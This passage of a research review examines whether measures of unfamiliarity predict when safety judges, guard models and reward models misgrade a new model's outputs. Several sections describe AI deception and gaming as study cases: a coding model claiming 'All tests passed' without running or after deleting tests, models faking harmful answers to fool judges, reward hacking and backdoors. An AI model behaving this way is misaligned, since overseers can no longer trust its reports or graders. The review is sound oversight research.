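A bigger problem, mentioned earlier, is that people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers then kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, which left 2,746. This selection makes every other judge look much worse than it would in ordinary use.

Suppose the models give 10,000 answers, 500 of them harmful, and a first judge flags 400 harmful answers and 500 harmless ones. A second judge also flags 400 harmful answers and 500 harmless ones, of which the first judge flagged 320 and 350. The second judge is right on 94% of the 10,000 answers. But among the answers the first judge flagged, it is right on 80% of the harmful ones and only 30% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 55% on a sample of those answers split evenly between harmful and harmless.

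The same filter can create a gap between models. If the two judges shared only 250 of their false alarms on a second model's answers, the second judge's accuracy in the balanced sample would be 65%, even though its error rates over all answers were the same for both models. The gap between 45% and 58% could therefore come partly from StrongREJECT.

Some of the gap could also be chance. The balanced sample contains about 137 answers for each combination of model and method of eliciting harmful answers, so a difference of 13 points is about two standard errors. This pair was also selected from many as an example. Averaged over the judges, answers from the smaller models were only slightly harder to grade. The audit is good evidence that judges fail on some difficult answers, but weaker evidence that the model's identity causes the failures, and it doesn't measure distance.

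Accuracy also depended on the request. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges graded most accurately, average accuracy rose from 57% to 70% (a figure caption gives the starting point as 53%). They seem to have used the same labels to choose those requests and to measure accuracy, so some of the gain is probably luck. Still, if accuracy differs this much between requests, a new model could change a judge's overall error rate by answering some requests and refusing others.

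The audit also tested whether agreement among judges indicates that they are right. If p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful, the measure of agreement is

S = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. When three of four judges agree, it is 0.19. On several requests the average was close to 1 even though the judges were consistently wrong. In a related test, one judge was right on 54% of all the answers but on only 17% of those that the other three all misjudged. If the judges made their mistakes independently, its accuracy would have stayed near 54%. A detector that looks for disagreement would therefore miss many of the answers that most need review.

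### Calibration across source models

Liu and colleagues, whose guard models scored lowest on Llama 2's responses by F1, also measured how well the guard models' confidence matched their accuracy. They sorted the predictions into groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

n_m is the number of predictions in group m, N is the total number of predictions, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A guard model that is 95% confident but right 70% of the time has a calibration error of 25 percentage points.

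Llama Guard, whose developers trained it on responses from Llama models, had both its worst F1 (44.4) and its best calibration error (10.5 points) on responses from Llama 2, one of ten source models. As suggested earlier, probably few of Llama 2's 69 responses were harmful. If Llama Guard caught 4 harmful responses and made 10 mistakes, its F1 would be 44.4 but its accuracy would be 86%. The calibration error also suggests that accuracy was high. The gap between overall accuracy and average confidence can't exceed the calibration error, so if Llama Guard was 90% confident on average, it was right on at least 79.5% of the responses.

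Read this way, Llama Guard did well on the responses that most resembled its training data, as supporters of detectors would expect. But some source models were easy for almost every guard model. Seven of the nine guard models, including one trained on Mistral's responses and two trained on Llama's, had their lowest calibration error on Qwen's responses. All nine also had low calibration errors on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacks in their test rarely worked on those two models. Refusals are easy to grade whichever model writes them, so a guard model could be more accurate on responses from a new, more cautious model, even if their style is unfamiliar.

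These figures are also noisy because each source model contributed only 33 to 69 responses. Even a perfectly calibrated guard model would show an average gap of about 12 points between its confidence and its accuracy in a group of five predictions made with 90% confidence.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Programs that detect machine-written text provide a natural experiment. Companies keep releasing new models to test them on, and researchers know the correct labels because they know who wrote each text. Detection differs from grading harm or quality, but it faces the same problem of unfamiliar sources.

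*Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors that relied heavily on the kinds of machine text they were trained on and adapted poorly to others.

Later tests are more mixed. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained five neural networks to recognise ChatGPT's answers in a collection called HC3, then tested them without retraining on answers from five other models. One network, built on the language model RoBERTa, had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.993 on HC3 questions, so the change of model hardly mattered. On a different collection of questions, ELI5, a network built on DeBERTa had AUROCs of only 0.499 to 0.607, regardless of which model wrote the answers. These figures are for different networks, so they don't directly compare the effects of changing the model and changing the questions,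 but the paper concludes that a change of domain is the main obstacle. All five new models were open and fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and may have been more like each other than like a new frontier model.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models from three generations, spanning 2023 to 2026. Each model wrote 1,000 texts and was then tested on distinguishing the texts of all 15 models from the same 1,000 human texts. None was trained specifically for the task.

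Accuracy depended much more on the detector than on the model that wrote the text. Average accuracy rose from 52.0% for the oldest generation of detectors to 93.7% for the newest. Averaged over all detectors, accuracy was 80% for Llama 3.3 70B, the easiest model, and 72.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest.

Some detectors lost a lot of accuracy, which that average doesn't show. One from the middle generation classified 67.5% of the texts correctly when Llama 3.3 wrote the AI texts, but only 40.9% when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them. The human texts were the same in both tests, so the detector's accuracy and F1 scores imply that it caught about 80% of Llama's texts but only 27% of Claude's. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, fell only from 99.9% to 98.9%. Nobody could have predicted from the difference between the two writers alone whether a detector's accuracy would drop sharply or barely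 change.

The results also suggest that newer text is harder to recognise for reasons other than unfamiliarity, since it lowered the accuracy of many detectors from its own generation too. The study includes a more direct test of familiarity, in which models judged their own writing, which should be the text most familiar to them. Yuan and colleagues found that models had no consistent advantage on their own texts, and Gemini's accuracy was lowest, at 94.2%, on its own. However, this tests familiarity with a writer, not whether a detector's score for a single text predicts an error.

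### Changing the embeddings and keeping the text

Some classifiers use a language model's embeddings instead of the text itself, which requires little extra compute if the model is already running. When a company updates that model, the same text can get a different embedding, so the classifier receives unfamiliar input even though the text hasn't changed.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such updates. They trained a simple linear classifier on embeddings of human-written online comments, half of them toxic, then added noise to the embeddings of the test comments:

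z′ = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖

where z is the original embedding, scaled to length 1, and ε is random noise. When the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of about 0.02, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. Someone who used average confidence as an estimate of accuracy would have put it at 73%, while the true figure was about 52%.

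Sahoo and colleagues say the noise turns the embedding by about one degree, but the turn must have been far larger. The embeddings have 896 coordinates, so noise of 0.02 in each adds up to a vector of length 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. A classifier's failure is less surprising after a turn that large.

They report that the AUROC also fell to about chance when they added the same vector to every embedding. This is puzzling because the change should shift all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and so leave their ranking almost intact.

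The paper acknowledges that real updates may change embeddings differently and that the size of such changes is unknown, so the experiment can't show how much a real update would harm a classifier. It does show that people should check resemblance on whatever the classifier receives as input. A two-sample test on the comments would have found no difference, because the comments were the same, but a distance computed from the embeddings should have easily revealed a 31-degree turn.

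This affects classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they grade, because those activations change with every new model, but not classifiers whose text encoder stays fixed when a new model comes out.

### Distance and error in one experiment

An older study comes closest to measuring unfamiliarity and error together. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a reward model, a classifier that scores how well an answer matches people's preferences. Its task was to pick the better of two summaries. LeVine and colleagues translated the English texts into French, Spanish and German, and used the energy score to separate translated examples from the originals:

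| What they translated | Reward model's accuracy | AUROC of the energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | – |
| The prompts | 70.3% | 0.63 |
| The responses | 65.7% | 0.73 |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.77 |

The reward model lost more accuracy on changes that were easier to detect, as supporters of detectors would predict. But the table has only three kinds of change, and the last combines the other two.

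The table also compares groups, not single examples. In the third row, the reward model is wrong on about 34% of the pairs with translated responses. If a detector flagged half of these pairs, the reward model could be wrong on 50% of the flagged half and 18% of the rest, or on 34% of each half, and the table would look the same. The flags would help in choosing what to review only in the first case, even though in both cases the energy score separates translated text from English and overall accuracy drops.

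Another weakness of the energy score is that it would probably flag a weaker model's worse answers as unfamiliar even if their style were familiar. It uses the reward model's scores for the two responses as logits, so it is high when both scores are low, and a reward model should also give two bad answers low scores.

In another experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced more and more words at random. When they changed the responses only a little, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When they changed them a lot, confidence fell too, and it matched accuracy even better than on ordinary text. The effect of translation resembled that of changing about 15% of the words. Moderately unfamiliar text may therefore be more dangerous than nonsense for people who rely on the classifier's confidence, and it is also harder to detect. (For heavily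 scrambled text, the researchers note that the original preference may no longer be correct.)

None of the studies discussed so far scores a new model's ordinary outputs for unfamiliarity and also has people check the classifier's grade for each one. Eiras and colleagues, Zhang and Coston, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* have human labels but no unfamiliarity scores. Sun and colleagues measured how easily models can be told apart, but not the errors of a classifier grading them. MOOD has both an unfamiliarity score and a correct label for each conversation, but the researchers built its test sets around chosen kinds of failure, so the results don't show how often unfamiliarity and error occur together in ordinary use.

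On this evidence, changes in style and source can make a classifier much less accurate, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the classifier, and some unfamiliar text is easy to grade. If the outputs are far from the validation data, it is reasonable to label some of them, but the distance is a poor estimate of how many of the classifier's grades are wrong.

### An experiment that would settle the question

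A good test would follow one classifier, with a fixed set of reference outputs, through many successive model releases. Researchers would give each new model the same prompts and calculate how far every output is from the reference set, using a few distance measures chosen in advance. People would then label a random sample of the outputs, including some that the classifier did not flag, without seeing the classifier's grade, the distance or the name of the model.

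For each release, researchers could test whether the outputs the classifier misgrades are farther from the reference outputs than those it grades correctly. Suppose it misgrades 50 of 500 labelled outputs. If distance were unrelated to error, the AUROC for separating the two groups by distance would be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.043. An AUROC of 0.6 would be 2.3 standard errors above chance, so a few hundred labels per release are enough to detect even a modest link. Zhang and Coston have fewer than that, with 423 hand labels across 11 models, or about 38 per model.

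Researchers could also compare releases to see whether the error rate rises more for models whose outputs, as a group, are farther from the validation data. The number of releases matters more for this test than the number of labels. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation between distance and error has to reach 0.88 with five releases, but only 0.50 with 16. Researchers would also need to report false negative and false positive rates separately, since the stories in *Know Thy Judge* moved the two in opposite directions. For rare harms, estimating both rates would take many more than 500 labels per release.

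Distance and error could be correlated across releases even if unfamiliarity caused none of the errors, because newer models may write answers that are both less like the old ones and harder to grade. To check this, researchers could run a reverse test like the one in Singh and colleagues' experiment, validating a second classifier on the newest model's outputs and applying it to older models. If that classifier does worse on the older models than on the newest, difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

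The two comparisons could also have different results. If distance predicts errors within a release but not across releases, reviewers can use a detector to choose what to read, but not to judge whether the old error rate still holds. If distance predicts errors only across releases, people can use a population test to decide when to validate the classifier again, and they should label a random sample when they do.

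## Can outputs that look familiar still be misjudged?

Suppose a coding model fixes a bug, runs the project's tests and ends its answer with "All tests passed." A newer model writes the same answer without running anything. The second answer is dishonest, but a classifier that reads only the answer has to give both the same grade.

Suppose that, in 1,000 such answers from each model, the older model had run the tests in 980 cases and the newer one in 700. If the classifier calls every answer honest, its error rate rises from 2% to 30%. This is pure concept shift, like the difference between Garg and colleagues' two worlds, so no check of the text can detect it. Two real models would also differ in wording, and a separator might detect that difference, but it would detect it just as easily if the newer model had run every test.

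If the input includes tool logs, which record the commands a model ran and their results, a claim backed by a test run is a different input from a claim without one. Claims without a test run make up 2% of the older model's outputs and 30% of the newer one's, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. With 200 outputs from each model, the difference between those shares would be about eight standard errors. The classifier must also read the logs, or its error rate will stay at 30% even after the check detects the shift.

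Logs aren't always enough either. A model could delete the failing tests and then run the rest. The log would show every remaining test passing, and the deletion might take up only one line among hundreds.

### When a few words decide the label

MOOD, the benchmark of failures left out of a guard model's training, includes two kinds of deception about functions: false claims that a function worked, and harmful function use that the assistant hides. The conversations include the function calls, so these sets test what happens when the evidence takes up a small part of the text, not when it is missing.

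Every method did badly. At a 1% false positive rate, the best recall among monitors built on Gemma 2 9B was 2.7% on the false claims and 14.7% on the hidden use. Feng and colleagues got the 14.7% by prompting a general instruction-following model to rate how well each conversation followed a set of written principles. That model was not a good monitor overall, since it caught only 50.1% of the familiar unsafe conversations, far fewer than the trained guard model.

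These conversations passed even though the detectors do react to some changes. With the Mahalanobis distance added, the guard model flagged nearly all of the harmless Swahili conversations. But a change of language affects every word, while a lie about a function call may affect only one sentence. Feng and colleagues also checked that the test sets were hard to pick out by simple measures such as length and complexity.

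The outputs still contained the words a classifier needed. Feng and colleagues trained one guard model on all the other kinds of failure together, and it caught many more cases of hidden function use than a group of guard models each trained on one of those kinds. Combined training made little difference on most of the other test sets. So at least for hidden function use, part of the problem was that the original guard model had not learned which details matter. Measuring resemblance to its training data can't reveal that, because the measure may also give those details little weight.

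### Convincing answers with nothing behind them

A classifier for harmful answers may rely on signs such as a list of ingredients followed by numbered steps. These signs work well in validation if the older models that wrote this way usually gave real instructions. A more capable model might produce the same signs without giving real instructions.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) told more than 80 models to respond to harmful requests with answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws that made them safe. They removed the refusals and had eight judges grade the rest. All eight, including the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard and StrongREJECT, mistook fakes for real harmful answers. Fakes from more capable models got higher harm scores, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled every judge. The original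 Llama Guard did best, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to miss harmful answers in general.

Models can also choose to do this. In another experiment, the researchers gave each model a harmful request and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply. Many models preferred to pretend. The choice had no clear relation to capability (a correlation of 0.21 across 41 models, which could easily be chance), and it varied within model families. Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often pretended. So a team that has validated its judge on one model can't assume that the next model in the family will behave the same way. Because the experiment explicitly offered pretending as an option, it doesn't show how often models fake answers in ordinary use.

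Whether the judges were wrong also depends on the rubric. The people who labelled answers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so code that would not run could still count as harmful. Calling a convincing fake recipe harmful might be correct under that rubric, but it is a false positive under a rubric about real danger.

Because fakes are hard to recognise, Panfilov and colleagues needed a way to verify that the models were faking. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on honest and dishonest statements of known facts. They then tested the probes on school mathematics problems rewritten around harmful topics. They could verify deception when a model solved the harmless version of a problem but gave a wrong answer to the harmful one after an instruction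 to deceive. The probes detected these cases with F1 scores of 73 to 96 for three models with 32 billion parameters, but only 8 for a model with 4 billion.

On the original harmful requests, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fakes from the three large models and less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. The probes might have been responding to the harmful topics, which this comparison can't rule out. A test on one of the three models helps rule it out, because during an automated attack its probe flagged 96% of the fake answers but classified genuinely compliant answers to the same kind of request as honest.

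GPT-5 did about as well as the probes when it read the models' written reasoning along with their answers to the mathematics problems (average F1 scores of 47 and 49 across eight models). The reasoning often included an explicit plan to deceive, much as a tool log would show that nobody ran the tests. This method depends on the model writing down its actual reasoning, and where models did not, both GPT-5 and the probes failed.

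Panfilov and colleagues tested judges and probes, not resemblance detectors, so nobody knows how many of these fakes a detector would flag. If the reference outputs include genuine harmful answers, many fakes would probably look familiar, since they share those answers' topic, layout and vocabulary. One fake named two chemicals that don't exist. Perplexity might be high on those names, but averaging it over the whole answer would hide most of the increase.

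### Selecting the outputs that a classifier misreads

A classifier can also become unreliable when people use its scores to choose outputs, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to dangerous requests, and 10 of them are harmful. The classifier catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. Its overall error rate is only 1%, but 93% of the answers it flags are harmless, so anyone who searches the 10,000 answers for one it flags will most likely find a harmless one.

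All 10,000 answers came from the same distribution, so comparing them with earlier answers from that model would show no change. The detector might flag the selected answers as unusual, but only if it can also pick up whatever caused the judge's errors.

Some attacks on language models search for outputs that a judge rates as harmful. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions of each request, with small random changes to the characters, and keeps the answer that the judge rates most harmful. GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's score to decide how to change the prompt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that much of the reported success of many attacks, including Best-of-N, comes from the judge's false positives. It recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. If an attack appears to succeed on 80% of requests but only a quarter of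 the flags are right, the corrected rate is 20%. This correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge misses.

Training has a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, developers often score a model's answers with a reward model and train the model to write more answers like the ones that score well. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out over random answers, but the best-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 on average, and half of that is error. If the model learns to write like its best-scoring answers, it also learns to exploit the errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

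Grading a new model with a judge that helped train it is risky, and using a different judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes would be little better.

Crude reward hacking is easy to notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that reliably lengthen their answers because the reward model favours length. A two-sample test on length would detect this. Once developers correct for length, however, the remaining errors have less obvious signs. The survey argues that detection during training must look beyond simple output properties, which a model can easily learn to game.

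Some evidence suggests that detectors can identify reward hacking if they use the right features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model that compresses each answer into a representation meant to keep only what matters for people's preferences. The paper computes the mean and covariance of these representations for answers the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. After training, the language model's reward-hacked answers consistently had larger Mahalanobis distances from this baseline than its normal answers did.

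But GPT-4 decided which answers counted as reward-hacked, so an answer that fooled both GPT-4 and the reward model would have been in the normal group. The experiment therefore shows that hacks GPT-4 can recognise stand out, but it provides little evidence about hacks that would fool another judge, which are the main worry here.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes reward hacking as difficult to detect from final outputs alone. It reports that linear classifiers on the activations of the model writing the answers reliably distinguished reward hacking from harmless behaviour, often early in the answer. However, these classifiers need examples of reward hacking to learn from, which people may not have for a new failure.

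### Looking for unusual causes inside the model

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do without such examples. It looks for outputs that a model produced for an unusual reason, even if the outputs themselves are ordinary. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows but does not report.)

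Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, with cameras pointed at it and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is going to replace it with a fake, the model may predict the same picture, but for a different reason. People can't tell the two predictions apart by looking at the pictures, but they might be able to by checking whether the usual explanation of the model's prediction still applies.

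Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over a trusted set of inputs. For a new input x*, we want to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary within the trusted set. This differs from ordinary outlier detection because a model might process unfamiliar text, such as a Swahili conversation, in its usual way. It might also produce a familiar sentence in an unusual way, such as writing "All tests passed" because of something other than test results it has just read.

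ARC had no precise definition of an explanation when Christiano wrote this, so experiments have used substitutes, mostly distances between activations. Mallen and Belrose (2023) built "quirky" language models for such tests, training them to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. An anomaly detector flagged this behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94.

The detector could have succeeded just by noticing the name, so EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, made the task harder. It used 16 names paired with correct answers and 16 paired with Bob's unreliable method, and some of the names appeared only in the test. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports that the best detector fitted only to trusted examples had an average AUROC of 0.87 on the new task. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test examples reached 0.94.

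Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report results for two models, Mistral 7B and the newer Llama 3.1 8B. These are average AUROCs for four of the ten tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

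Detection worked well on arithmetic for both models. On city populations, it worked for Mistral but was no better than guessing for Llama. Llama had learned the quirk for this task and for sentiment. The detectors also did poorly with Llama on three other tasks, but Llama had not properly learned the quirk on those, so there was little to detect.

Bob's method sometimes gives the right answer, so the two kinds of prompt can lead to the same output for different reasons. On Mistral, the detector based on Mahalanobis distance between activations had an AUROC of 0.83 when the answers agreed and 0.79 when they differed, so it did not need a wrong or unusual answer to work. This is encouraging for the "All tests passed" case, but the prompts still contained different names, and part of the signal may have come from those.

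EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* attributes some of the failures on Llama to a weaker quirk, but notes that Llama was still "unambiguously quirky". The group concluded that models might develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods can't reliably detect. Two other types of detector did no better than the Mahalanobis distance, and the group made the work a lower priority.

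A newer method has better results on a different task. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They make many slightly altered copies of a model by changing its weights at random. If the normal mechanism produced an output, changes that make a copy worse on trusted examples should also make it less likely to give that output. The score is

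score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[ loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w) ]

where w stands for the altered weights, ŷ is the output that the original model gave for x, and the correlation runs over the copies. A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the output.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. In language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, even in models altered to defeat activation-based detectors. They argue that a backdoor must not disturb the model's normal behaviour, so it tends to depend on weights that normal behaviour hardly uses.

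That explanation may not extend to failures that arise on their own. If training rewarded a model for claiming success whether or not it had run the tests, the same mechanism might produce both the true claims and the false ones. The mechanism behind the trusted examples would then account for both.

### A new model has no baseline

All these methods need a record of the model's normal behavior, which doesn't exist for a new model. Activations can't be compared between models, because the tenth number in one model's list is unrelated to the tenth number in another's. Johnston and colleagues fitted separate detectors to Mistral and Llama. Keenan and colleagues' method needs trusted examples on which the model under test behaves normally. Somebody has to check the new model's outputs to get those examples, which is the work that a resemblance check was supposed to avoid.

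Checking the new model's outputs may still take less work than a full validation, because the checked outputs can be easy ones. In EleutherAI's experiments, the trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test examples from the hardest quarter. A team could similarly check a new model on short programs, where it is easy to see what happened, and then use the detector on long ones.

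The team would have to check how the model reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right. Suppose the new model never runs tests, but its short programs are so simple that they would pass anyway. If people run the tests themselves, they will find that the model's claim "All tests passed" is true every time and put these answers in the trusted set. The detector will then treat claiming that tests passed without running them as normal. Outsiders would find this check harder because they usually can't see the internals of a company's model.

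Another option is to look for anomalies inside the classifier. The classifier doesn't change when a new model comes out, so the baseline from the reference outputs remains usable. The Mahalanobis distance on a guard model's activations is a simple version of this, as is the distance in the reward model described above. This could help when a new model has learned to exploit the classifier, if the classifier reaches its mistaken grade in an unusual way. It can't help when the text is identical, because the classifier's activations will be identical too.

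### What a pass still rules out

Defenders of resemblance checks can reply that outputs that look familiar account for only some of a classifier's possible errors. If a new model's outputs pass the check, they are much less likely to be in a new language such as Swahili, scrambled, or mostly stories when the old ones were mostly essays. Any of these changes could have raised the classifier's error rate.

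This reply has a mathematical form. Let δ be half the sum of |q(x) − p(x)| over all texts, which is the share of outputs that would have to change to turn the old mix into the new one. If the chance of error on each text, e(x), has stayed the same and lies between a lowest value and a highest value, then

|new error rate − old error rate| ≤ δ · (highest e − lowest e)

In the storytelling example, half the outputs would have to change, and e(x) is 5% for essays and 30% for stories, a difference of 25 points. The limit is therefore 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 points, which is exactly the rise from 7.5% to 20%.

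A separator gives some idea of δ. The best possible separator, tested on equal numbers of old and new outputs, has an accuracy of (1 + δ)/2. If its accuracy is 52%, δ is 4%, and the error rate can't have changed by more than four percentage points, whatever the classifier's weaknesses. This bound requires no labels for the new model's outputs.

However, it rarely applies in full. Separators can often tell chat models apart with 97% accuracy, which makes δ at least 94% and the limit useless. A low accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a better separator might have found a difference this one missed. And even a four-point rise in the error rate can be serious when harm is rare. If 2% of the outputs are harmful, the classifier could go from catching all of them to missing all of them while its overall error rate rises by only two points.

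The formula's main weakness is its assumption that e(x) has stayed the same. In the "All tests passed" case, δ is zero, so the formula implies that the error rate can't have changed, but it rose by 28 points.

### Auditing the outputs that pass

A pass is more reassuring when more of the possible failures would have shown up as unfamiliar text. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a classifier has become much less accurate on a new model, and a check passes 90% of the time when the classifier has not. If the check catches 60% of such failures, a pass lowers the chance to 23%. If it catches only 20%, because capable models mostly fail in familiar-looking ways, a pass lowers the chance only to 37%. None of the experiments above measures the share of failures a check would catch on a new model's ordinary outputs.

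Human audits could measure how often a classifier misjudges outputs that look familiar. Researchers would run the check on a new model's outputs, take a random sample of those that passed, mix in some reference outputs, and have people label everything blind, as in the experiment proposed earlier. The classifier also makes mistakes on reference outputs, so the audit would test whether it makes more on new outputs that look equally familiar. If a team uses a judge's scores to choose which outputs to use, the sample should come from the chosen outputs.

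The labellers could grade each output twice, first from only the text that the classifier sees and then with the logs, the model's written reasoning and the chance to rerun any code. If the classifier's error rate is 6% by the first set of labels and 15% by the second, the labellers could not see most of its mistakes from the text alone, and the remedy is to give the classifier more to read. If both sets of labels give 15%, the evidence was in the text, and a better classifier might find it.

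The audit's reliability depends on the accuracy of the second set of labels. Panfilov and colleagues point out that neither people without expertise nor weaker models can tell whether a frontier model's chemical recipe is real. Audits should therefore start with tasks where someone can check the outcome, such as programs with tests or mathematics with known answers. The results might not apply to tasks that nobody can check, where mistakes on familiar-looking outputs could be more common.
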